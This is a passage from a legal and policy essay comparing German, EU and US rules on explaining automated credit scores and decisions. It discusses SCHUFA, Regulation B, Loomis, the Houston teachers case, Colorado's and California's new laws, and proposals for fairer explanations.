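The zeros make it possible to work out every weight from one letter. Leaving out her income of $40,000 costs her 80 points, so each $1,000 is worth 2 points. Leaving out two years in the job costs 10 points, so each year is worth 5. Leaving out $10,000 of debt adds 10 points, so each $1,000 of debt subtracts 1. Only the two thresholds remain hidden, and any counterfactual explanation the lender also sent would reveal the pass mark.

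Using averages reveals less than using zeros, because she would need to know the averages to work out the weights. The choice also changes the advice she gets. With zeros, she learns that her debt lowered her score from 90 to 80. With averages, replacing her debt lowers her score to 68, so the debt seems to have helped her. The order was meant to constrain the bureau, but it leaves the lender the same choice of comparison that produced two different principal reasons under Regulation B.

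The Bayreuth judges did not expect their order to expose any secrets. They reasoned that a formula would help third parties but not the claimant, while a list of changed scores would help her avoid what lowered her score without letting anyone rebuild the system. They added that the bureau's position probably rests less on its software than on the many firms that regularly send it data. The bureau had also announced that it would provide comparable information in future cases.

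The point about data is persuasive for SCHUFA but weaker for a new lender with little except its formula. How easily someone could rebuild the system from explanation letters depends on the model. Suppose a bureau adds up points for 100 criteria, each with five possible answers. A letter like the one in the Bayreuth case reveals the points for one answer to each criterion, so five people whose answers differed on every criterion could together reconstruct all 500 values. If the criteria affect one another, each letter shows only how much each fact counted for that person, and a copier would need far more letters.

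The judgment was provisionally enforceable. Bavaria's public case-law database lists no later decision in the case, but that does not rule out an appeal. Like the Federal Court of Justice, the Bayreuth court limited the right to scores that had led to a refusal and rejected blanket claims of secrecy. It required more detail than the Federal Court of Justice, which requires an account of each type of data but not of each fact. Lower courts will now probably look first to the Federal Court of Justice.

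### Section 37a

Germany has since changed its law. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, lets firms make automated decisions based on scores if they meet certain conditions. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee set out the text and the reasons for it in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Bundestag, 2026).

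A score may not use age, gender, name, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, addresses, or especially sensitive data such as health data. The ban on address data has no exceptions, and it is unclear from the wording whether it covers how long someone has lived at an address, which earns points in SCHUFA's new score. Firms must be able to show, using a recognised statistical method, that the data they do use is relevant to the behaviour they predict.

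The duty to explain is in paragraph 4. If a person asks, whoever produced the score must tell her, in clear and simple language:

- the personal data and criteria used for the score
- the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria relative to each other, that influence the score most
- how much the particular score tells a reader
- the scores produced and who received them

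The firm has to keep this information for a year, so it can't escape a request by deleting the records. For the third item, the committee suggests stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who don't. Zero means the score does no better than chance, and one means it separates them perfectly. The committee also recommends comparing the person's score with the scores of other parts of the population.

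Paragraph 4 gives the right to anyone about whom a firm has produced a score of this kind, without requiring a refusal. This would answer much of Hubrig's objection for Germany. A court could still read that limit into the new law, because the law creates an exception to Article 22 and the committee modelled the law's transparency duties on existing EU rules.

The law covers scores that firms calculate for their own decisions as well as those from credit bureaus. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected that the European ruling behind the reform concerned only credit bureaus and that the reform need not go further. If the example lender operated in Germany and its score counted as a probability, the applicant could ask for its criteria and their relative weights. The lender would have to tell her, in some form, that income, tenure and debt count in the ratio 2 : 5 : −1,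 and that her score was 80. From her own figures and the score, she could then work out that the weights are exactly 2, 5 and −1, which would give her the formula.

The applicant would not learn the thresholds, because they are not on the list. A counterfactual about income gives her a point on the decision boundary but no weights. She gets the weights under section 37a, but does not learn that 90 points would have been enough. Neither tells her about the loan at 9%. The new duty would therefore stop a lender from hiding that tenure counts, but the lender could still choose not to mention the cheaper loan.

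A lender whose model has three inputs can hardly avoid listing them all. A firm with a hundred criteria has to disclose the weights of only the most influential ones, and the law does not set a number or a way to measure influence. The firm could rank its criteria by their effect on this person's score or on scores in general, and the two rankings may differ. In this respect section 37a resembles the American duty to give principal reasons, although it also requires weights.

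The committee expected little additional work. It estimated that the rules would affect about a dozen companies and cost them a total of €346,000 a year, mostly for storing data and answering some 20,000 people who contest a score. Companies had told it that they already handled such requests and that the main change was the storage period. The estimate does not include the value of trade secrets that firms might lose by disclosing weights.

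Neither Section 37a nor the committee's reasons for it mention trade secrets. The credit bureau CRIF (2024) had complained of unequal treatment in the protection of business secrets in a statement on an earlier draft. The final text neither explicitly allows firms to withhold weights as secrets nor forbids them to try. A firm that wants to withhold a weight will probably invoke the GDPR and recital 63, and would then have to give the weight to a court or authority. Withholding it will be harder than before because the legislature has listed weights among the things people may know.

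## United States: reasons are owed, the model may stay secret

German law now entitles people to know which criteria weighed most in their scores. American credit law instead requires lenders to give reasons, and has never required them to disclose their models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the key factors behind any credit score it used. In effect, a lender that gives a few true and specific reasons may keep the rest of its model secret.

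### What a refusal notice contains

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1691(d), a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can either give its reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them, in which case it must answer within 30 days of her request. A lender can refuse someone in this sense even if she has not filled in a form. For example, the CFPB counts it as a refusal if a lender tells someone asking about a mortgage that it would not approve her because of a bankruptcy in her record.

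The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a lender relies on a credit bureau's report. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681m, the lender must name the bureau and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score, the key factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. Section 1681g limits the key factors to four, or five if one of them is recent credit inquiries, and requires the bureau to list them in order of importance. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to list their reasons in any particular order.

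An applicant can therefore receive two lists that don't match. The first gives the bureau's factors for her credit score, and the second gives the lender's reasons for refusing her, which may involve something the bureau never sees, such as her income. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender cannot use the first list in place of the second.

The second list can still be very short. Since "length of residence" is a sufficient reason, the example lender could probably tell the refused applicant only "length of employment; income". She can guess that more of each would have helped, but not whether she needs two more years in her job or ten. In the case that Barocas and colleagues describe, where five years in a job counts against an applicant, she would even be wrong to guess that more time in her job would have helped.

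However, those few words must be accurate. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on a sample form. If it considers only bank references, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The duty to give reasons also covers refusals more fully than higher prices. Under Regulation B, a lender that offers different terms from those requested doesn't have to give reasons if the applicant accepts them. So a borrower with 95 points who asks the example lender for its 9% loan and accepts its offer of the 18% loan instead has no right to reasons under that rule. If the lender charged her more because of her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires it to tell her so, but not to tell her what would have qualified her for the 9% loan.

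### Secrecy and ignorance as excuses

Neither statute lets a lender withhold its reasons because they are trade secrets. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the CFPB's position as barring lenders from telling applicants only that they fell short of proprietary standards. Most lenders would gain little from a trade-secret exemption, because the notice already omits the weights, the thresholds and the comparison group. An exemption would mainly help a lender that had discovered an unusual predictor and would otherwise have to name it in its notices.

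A lender may also be unable to give reasons because it doesn't know them. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately, as Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) reports. In a footnote, the bureau added that a lender using after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to check that the methods' approximations are accurate. This would cover methods such as SHAP and LIME, but it would not settle which comparison group to use.

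In Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders using complex models not to rely on the sample form's checklist when the actual reason was something else. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or the goods she bought.

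The CFPB asked for more detail than a reason like "length of residence" gives. It still did not make lenders describe how a factor affected the decision, but it used the requirement of specificity to narrow what counts as naming a factor. A reason such as "purchases at payday lenders" is much more useful to a customer than "purchasing history", but it also reveals more to a rival about what the lender has found.

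The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, and issued no replacement for it at the time. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the bureau reasoned that nobody could be entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The status of the 2023 circular is less clear.

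The statute, Regulation B and its official interpretation still apply after the withdrawal, and none of them contains an exception for models that a lender cannot understand. A lender that sends no reasons is therefore still breaking the law, and applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But applicants no longer have a clear statement from the regulator to cite, and lenders have more room to argue that a vague reason is specific enough.

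### A secret score in a criminal sentence

In credit, the lender has access to the model or can demand reasons from its supplier. But public bodies have used scores whose formula neither they nor the person being scored could see. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider such a score at sentencing.

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment by COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

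Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights and how it calculated scores as trade secrets. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he couldn't test whether his score was accurate. He also objected that the score was based on the behaviour of groups and took account of his sex. His expert testified that the court did not know which population COMPAS had compared him with.

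The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see the score and check the facts behind it, which came from his criminal record and his own answers. The sentencing judge had the same report as Loomis and knew no more about the formula. The judge had also cited other grounds and later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

The court did restrict the future use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports containing them must warn the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about their treatment of minority offenders. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the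 court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

Checking the inputs does little to catch errors in the formula. Suppose an applicant to the example lender earns $45,000, has two years in her job and owes $10,000. She scores exactly 90, enough for a loan. If a programmer had entered the weight of debt as −2 instead of −1, the lender would give her 80 points and refuse her. Checking her file would not reveal the error, because every fact in it would be correct.

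### Teachers' jobs and a score nobody could check

A federal court in Texas took that kind of error seriously a year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much a teacher has added to their progress. The software company SAS, which supplied EVAAS, kept the source code and calculations secret. The district did not verify the scores, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs.

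The court applied an established rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. The teachers' expert said that nobody could recalculate or contest a score without SAS's equations, code and assumptions, and the district did not rebut this. The scores also depended on each other, so correcting one could change others across the district. The court inferred that the district would be reluctant to correct a mistake even if a teacher found one.

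The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It held that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact". The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that the ratings were too unreliable to be rational, and sent the due process claim towards trial. The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

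### Why the two cases point different ways

It seems odd that courts gave a teacher's job more protection against a secret formula than a defendant's liberty. The role of the score partly explains the difference. The Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS had only confirmed what the sentencing judge already thought, whereas the Houston district could treat a low score as the ground for dismissing a teacher. The Houston court also had uncontradicted evidence that teachers could not find errors, and it only had to decide whether their claim could go to trial.

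The courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. In Wisconsin it was enough to check the facts that went into the score, while in Texas a teacher had to be able to find a mistake in the score itself. The Texas view is more convincing, since a score can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. The Wisconsin court could have reached a similar result without exposing Northpointe's formula by barring judges from considering scores that a defendant cannot test.

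The claim that a score made no difference is also hard to verify. A judge who has read that a defendant is a high risk may sincerely believe he would have decided the same way without the score. Loomis could not disprove such a claim, just as a customer rejected by a bank cannot easily prove that the bank relied on her SCHUFA score.

Neither case directly helps the applicant at the example lender, because the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, not private lenders. A private lender can refuse her using a formula that nobody outside the company can check, provided it gives its principal reasons. Any wider duty has to come from legislation.

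### Colorado's exemption for trade secrets

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on such systems, but that law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

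The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing, education and public benefits when the output of an automated system materially influences them. After an unfavourable decision, the firm has 30 days to give the person a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it. The person can also request the types, categories and sources of the personal data used, and human review of the decision to the extent commercially reasonable.

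Section 6-1-1704(5) lets a firm withhold trade secrets, but the firm must tell the person that it has done so. The bill uses Colorado's existing definition of a trade secret, and the example lender's 9% threshold would have a good chance of meeting it.

Nobody has to check the claim before the firm relies on it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person who learns that a firm has withheld something cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give a firm 60 days to correct a violation that seems correctable, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is unlikely to pay for much inspection of secret models. In the EU, a firm that wants to withhold a secret has to take it to a court or an authority.

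The replaced Colorado law was a little closer to the European arrangement. It allowed the attorney general to demand documents from the companies that develop such systems, exempted those documents from public records requests, and let developers mark them as trade secrets. The new act requires firms to keep records for three years but contains no similar procedure, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

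A developer may also withhold information from the firm that makes the decision. It has to give its customers the information they need to write these notices, in a form that protects its trade secrets, and must tell them if it withholds something. The person who reviews a decision must understand the main factors behind the system's output, but the law does not require anyone to show them the source code or the weights. An employer that buys a system could therefore, like the judge who sentenced Loomis, use its output without being able to see how it was calculated.

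### Draft rules and the objection to disclosing scores

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. According to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state filed its first proposals on 11 August 2026, and an interim draft followed on 6 October.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would limit how firms can use the exemption. A developer that withholds information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and still give its customers enough information to comply, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret. A firm that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be in violation, even if it had bought an opaque model. The draft requires less of firms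 dealing with the public, which would have to tell a person that they had withheld something but not justify it.

The reasons would resemble those in Regulation B. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal policies would not. The draft goes further than Regulation B if a score was among the principal reasons, because the firm would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant pays a larger deposit because a model rated her likelihood of damaging property at 82 out of 100.

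Lenders that already send the notice required by federal law would be exempt from part of this. They would only need to add how to request information about the system and how to exercise the new rights. Even this would help the refused applicant. If she asked which types of data the lender had used, she would see employment on the list and might hesitate to change jobs.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business federation, including one to a provision that would let people obtain their final score on request. The Chamber argues that the score could help someone reverse-engineer the model, and wants firms to disclose only the categories of data behind it.

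The example lender shows that this can happen. Suppose it discloses the scores of the three refused applicants who compared their letters earlier:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40,000 | 2 | $10,000 | 80 |
| Second | $40,000 | 3 | $10,000 | 85 |
| Third | $40,000 | 2 | $20,000 | 70 |

The second applicant's extra year adds five points, and the third applicant's extra $10,000 of debt subtracts ten, or one per $1,000. That leaves 80 points for the first applicant's $40,000 of income, or two per $1,000. They now know all three weights but not the two thresholds.

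The objection is much weaker for larger models, where each score gives only one equation in thousands of unknowns. Lenders already have to disclose credit scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and this has not stopped FICO from keeping its formula secret or raising its prices. A narrower exemption for very small models would address the Chamber's concern better than hiding every score.

The Chamber also opposes the interim draft's presumption that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. The firm can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the rule confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for her own reasons. That is true, but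 the firm, not the consumer, has the records that could show this. For much the same reason, Germany's courts presume that a bank relied on a SCHUFA score.

The Chamber also wants the state to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cut-offs. This request would matter more to the example lender. If people had set its model's weights and thresholds, the lender could argue that the law didn't cover the model at all, even though it refuses applicants automatically.

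### California's rules

California's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decisions, which the state's Office of Administrative Law approved (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*). Firms must comply from 1 January 2027, the same day that Colorado's law takes effect. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, California's rules cover fewer firms than Colorado's, leaving out those below certain revenue and data thresholds, and apply only to systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person who understands its output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

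Within that narrower scope, California requires firms to disclose more about the model itself than Colorado's statute does. Before using the system, a firm must notify people and explain which categories of personal information affect the output. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, including the system's parameters and the output about them.

But sections 7220 and 7222 of the regulations exempt trade secrets from both the notice and the answer. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, asked the agency to remove these protections while the rules were in draft, but the agency kept them. The exemption weakens the most valuable part of the right. If an employer scored job applicants with a formula like the example lender's, the formula's parameters would be its weights, and the employer would have a strong claim that these are trade secrets. A rejected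 candidate could learn her score and which facts counted, but the employer could withhold how much each one counted.

In California, as in Colorado, the firm first decides what is secret, and the person cannot sue over that decision. The privacy agency or the state attorney general would have to act. California gives these officials somewhat more information, because firms must assess the risks of these systems and hand over the assessments on request. An official could compare what a firm told a candidate with what it wrote about the system's logic in its assessment.

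Many borrowers would not benefit, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. That information includes most of what people tell a lender in a loan application. These borrowers would still get reasons mainly from the federal notice.

| Law | What the person can learn | Trade secrets | Who can enforce it |
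|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal reasons for a refusal | No exemption from giving reasons | The applicant and regulators |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | The system's role and the types and sources of data | Exempt, but the firm must tell the person that it withheld something | The attorney general |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | How the system used her data, and its output | Exempt | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

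The state laws require firms to give more information than Regulation B does, but also let them withhold more. None of the three requires a lender to mention a cheaper loan. Colorado's August draft has one general rule that might cover self-dealing, because it forbids notices that are accurate but misleading. A lender that truthfully told every refused applicant how to qualify for its 18% loan, but never mentioned its 9% loan, could be breaking that rule. The attorney general would still need to see the lender's thresholds to prove a violation.

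## Arrangements that could ease the conflict

European and American law both allow a lender to leave its cheaper loan out of an explanation, as long as what it says is true. Six proposals would narrow that freedom, and most of them would require the decision maker to reveal part of a trade secret. They also differ in who could check compliance, and a decision maker can easily ignore a duty that nobody can check.

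### Publishing the method, or fixing it by rule

Barocas and colleagues think every firm should at least tell people how it generates its explanations, and they want US credit law to require this. The example lender could comply by adding two sentences to its letters: "We report the smallest single change that would have brought you to our lowest passing score. We judge the size of a change by how much our past applicants differ from one another."

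The refused applicant would learn from the words "lowest passing score" that there is a higher one, and she could ask what loan terms it would get her. The lender could no longer switch distance measures from one letter to the next without breaking its own rule. But it would still choose the rule, and it could choose one that always leads to the 18% loan.

How much the lender reveals depends on how it measures distance. Suppose it adds up the scaled changes and publishes the spreads it uses for scaling ($10,000 for income, one year for tenure and $8,000 for debt). The $5,000 more income in the applicant's letter is half a spread, so she can infer that any other single change would also have had to be at least half a spread, meaning at least half a year more in her job or $4,000 less debt. In fact she needed two more years or $10,000 less debt, so these limits reveal little about the weights.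 If the lender used straight-line distance, the same disclosure would let her work out the whole formula from one letter. A lender that fears copying would therefore add up the changes, and its letters would never mention tenure or debt.

A legislature or regulator could choose the method instead. A stricter Regulation B might accept only the near-pass method and define the comparison group, for example as the 100 most recent applicants who scored just above the pass mark. It might also require one counterfactual for each interest rate the lender offers. The applicant would then hear about both loans, and the lender could no longer profit from choosing which letter to send. But the rule would also help a rival find the threshold for the cheap loan.

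Checking compliance properly requires access to the model and the code. Consumer organisations could still catch crude violations by comparing the letters people receive, since two people with identical records should get the same explanation.

The main objection is that no single rule suits everyone. A rule that favours small changes in income helps someone who expects a raise but not someone who cannot work more hours. *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018), a report by Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV), addresses part of this problem. It argues that consumer organisations should help the legislature decide which criteria are essential to consumers.

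### A duty to explain in the applicant's interest

A fiduciary duty would require the lender to act in the applicant's best interests, without prescribing how. Lawyers, company directors and some financial advisers already owe such a duty to the people who rely on them. Barocas and colleagues see two reasons to extend it to firms that explain decisions. An applicant may be unable to plan sensibly around a complex model, however it is explained, and the firm advising her may profit if she takes a particular course of action.

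What the lender must disclose depends on how demanding its duty to the applicant is. The letter about the 18% loan would satisfy a duty not to harm her, because she gains by acting on it. The lender would have to mention the 9% loan, from which she would gain more, only if it had a duty to serve her as well as possible.

The duty would not require the lender to publish its model, although it might have to mention the cheaper loan. Enforcement would be weak because the applicant would first have to suspect that a cheaper loan existed and then persuade a court to examine how the lender chose what to say in its letter.

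The law professor Jack Balkin proposed applying the idea to technology companies, so that firms such as Facebook and Google would be "information fiduciaries" that owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, and that these would conflict with loyalty to users whenever users' interests and profits diverged. They doubted that a business built on watching people and selling advertisers access to them could be loyal to those people. They also feared that the framework would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

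The example lender faces this conflict of loyalties too. If 5% of its borrowers paying 18% interest default, it earns about $810 on an average loan of $10,000, compared with $390 at 9%. If 1,000 applicants a year aimed for the cheaper loan after a fuller letter, the shareholders would lose about $420,000. But laws routinely require companies to forgo profits, and directors do not wrong shareholders by obeying them. A duty to "act in her best interests" is harder to follow than a duty to "mention your cheapest loan" because directors have to guess how much profit it requires them to give up.

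Khan and Pozen's point about business models applies less to a lender, which earns its money by lending, than to the advertising platform that Greene and colleagues proposed. Khan and Pozen's fear of complacency applies to both, because a vague duty might satisfy lawmakers who would otherwise have written a specific rule. But a vague duty would also cover tricks that no rule-maker had foreseen.

A lender with a duty to serve an applicant's best interests would still need to know what she wants, including whether she plans to change jobs. The duty would therefore have to cover confidentiality as well, and stop the lender from using her answers to set her interest rate.

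### A counterfactual as a binding promise

Wachter and colleagues would require a lender to honour a counterfactual explanation even after retraining its model. Barocas and colleagues say lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession.

A binding promise would also change what the lender writes. If the statement "If your income had been $45,000, you would have received the loan" were binding, it could commit the lender to lending to the applicant on that income even after she had changed jobs. To protect itself, the lender would add conditions, such as "If within 12 months you earn $45,000, have at least two years in your current job and owe no more than $10,000, we will lend you $10,000 at 18%." She would then know that her tenure and debt count, and she would keep her job. She would also see the interest rate and might ask about a lower one.

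She could enforce the promise with a payslip and the letter, without seeing the model. But the lender would still choose what to promise, and it could keep promising only the 18% loan.

Each letter would list every input and reveal one point on the decision boundary, so a few applicants who pooled their letters could rebuild the formula.

The main objection is that the lender would carry the risk of a changing economy. If 200 people return with the promised changes and 5% of them default, the lender earns about $162,000. If a recession raises defaults to 15%, it loses about $74,000. Lenders would respond by shortening the deadline or by promising a loan at $50,000 of income when $45,000 is enough. In the United States, they could also go back to sending only principal reasons. A short deadline would rule out some good advice, since a promise that lasts 12 months doesn't help someone who needs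 two more years in her job.

### Confidential inspection by outside auditors

An auditor who has promised confidentiality could inspect the model, the settings of the explanation software, the interest rates and the letters, and publish only the findings. European courts and authorities already review secrets in this way when one person demands an explanation. An auditor could examine all the letters together and ask about the 9% loan, which a court reviewing a single refusal has little reason to do.

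At the example lender, the auditor might report that all 1,000 letters from the past year were accurate and followed the lender's stated rule, and that none mentioned its cheaper loan. This would expose the practice without revealing a weight or a threshold, and the lender would keep its trade secrets as long as the auditor kept the rest confidential.

But if no law or published rule says which explanation the lender should give, the auditor can check only whether the explanation is accurate and consistent, and a lender that chooses explanations in its own interest can pass that check. Randomness in explanation software also makes cherry-picking harder to detect, but requiring firms to store the exact random settings would largely solve this.

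Inspection also gives the applicant nothing to act on. For years, German data protection authorities could learn how SCHUFA calculated its scores, while consumers had to guess what counted. The SVRV argued that if a score became too complex for individual consumers to follow, consumer organisations and other non-governmental organisations should be able to follow it, as well as supervisory authorities. These groups have more reason than a paid auditor to look for problems, and they don't depend on the lender for their next contract. But each additional inspector makes a leak more likely.

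### A model simple enough to publish

The decision maker could instead use a model it can publish without serious harm to its business. SCHUFA's new score is a large-scale test of this approach. SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same number.

With the points that Jäger lists and SCHUFA's own page on bank contracts, a consumer can calculate her score by hand. Take a woman who has just moved out of a flat where she lived for 20 years:

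| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Two months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | None | 117 |
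| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record of instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 840 |

Her score was 934 before she moved, so the move lowered it by 94 points. She can also see everything that separates her from the maximum of 999: 94 points for her address, 55 for a mortgage and 10 for an instalment loan that she has taken out and repaid. SCHUFA cannot choose which to tell her about, because she can see all three.

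The table also prevents a mistake like the one that lost the refused applicant her tenure. SCHUFA gives more points for older bank contracts, so someone without one might open an account to improve her score. But having no bank contract earns 18 points, because there is no account to overdraw. A new contract earns 0 points at first, 3 after three months, 12 after a year and 23 after four years. Her score would fall and take more than a year to recover.

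Gaming seems a modest risk here. A person can earn up to 508 points, more than half the maximum, from a clean payment record and the age of an account, a card and an address, all of which take time to build up. Someone could borrow and repay a small sum to gain 10 points, but she would have fewer points than before while the loan was open.

The consumer federation vzbv was more critical. Its June 2026 assessment, based on cases that advice centres recorded between March and May, found structural weaknesses in how well people can follow the scores and in how fair the scores are. Some complaints concern the data that go into the table. One man found that SCHUFA had the wrong figure for how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he supplied a registration certificate that he had to pay for, and it did not tell him where the wrong data had come from. With up to 94 points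 at stake, a published table is of limited use to someone who cannot get his record corrected.

Other people understood the table but disliked its effect on them. They told advisers that they felt forced to consider their score before switching to a cheaper bank or provider. One suspected that rewarding people for keeping a credit card for over 15 years mainly benefits the banks. SCHUFA still decides what counts, but publishing the table ended its discretion over explanations and lets people see what they are objecting to.

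### What SCHUFA has not published

Consumers cannot always tell whether the published score is the one a company used. According to Jäger, about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were going to use it at first and half by the end of 2026, while banks were not due to switch until 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia asked which score would apply in the meantime and how SCHUFA would calculate it. SCHUFA describes the older industry scores only in general terms, saying that it assigns people to statistical groups with similar past records.

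The separate mortgage score uses different criteria and weights, and more specialised models are to follow, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). Companies can obtain additional data, such as the number of a person's loans and the size of her credit and leasing commitments. IT Finanzmagazin defends specialised models, since a bank that assessed a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan would manage its risks badly, but it objects that consumers see one score while other tools remain hidden.

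SCHUFA probably did not build the mortgage score to escape its own transparency, because Hesse reports that it has offered that score since summer 2025, months before the new one appeared. But the arrangement shows how a firm could do so, by publishing the model it uses for small decisions and making the important ones with another. The firm would then be free to choose a model, much as it was once free to choose an explanation. A rule requiring a firm to publish every model it uses for a given kind of decision would close this gap, but it would burden the firm much more.

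Few people may look at the published table. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked. That weakens the claim that transparency puts consumers on an equal footing with their bank. Publication is still useful, because a person who has just been refused a loan has a reason to look, and advisers and journalists can use the table on behalf of people who never look at it.

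### Whether simple models are accurate enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that firms should replace opaque models with interpretable ones instead of explaining them after the fact. An explanation that approximates a model must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model would be the model itself. She argued that simple models often predict as well as complicated ones when the inputs have a clear meaning, such as income and debt. She suggested that firms should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

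The usual reply is that simplicity costs accuracy, and that people who would have repaid lose their loans as a result. Zhong and colleagues, who include Rudin, compared a short set of if-then rules with two complicated models on three credit datasets. They trained each model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest:

| Data | Records tested | Rules | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
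| FICO credit risk | About 2,090 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German credit | 200 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Loan approvals | 96 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

On the German data, the largest gap is two people, and on the loan approvals the rules were right about one more person than boosted trees. Only the FICO dataset is large enough to support much of a conclusion, and there the rules were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the best model. A lender with 10,000 applicants would make about 170 more wrong predictions by using the rules. That loss matters, but it hardly rules out simple models. The datasets have between 11 and 23 inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up a model that uses years of account transactions.

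Publishing a model also lets rivals copy it, a harm that accuracy figures don't capture. This would hurt the example lender more than SCHUFA, which would still have its payment data. Zhong and colleagues worry that the risk of copying leads firms to avoid simple models and rely on opaque ones with unfaithful explanations.

### True explanations that shield the boundary

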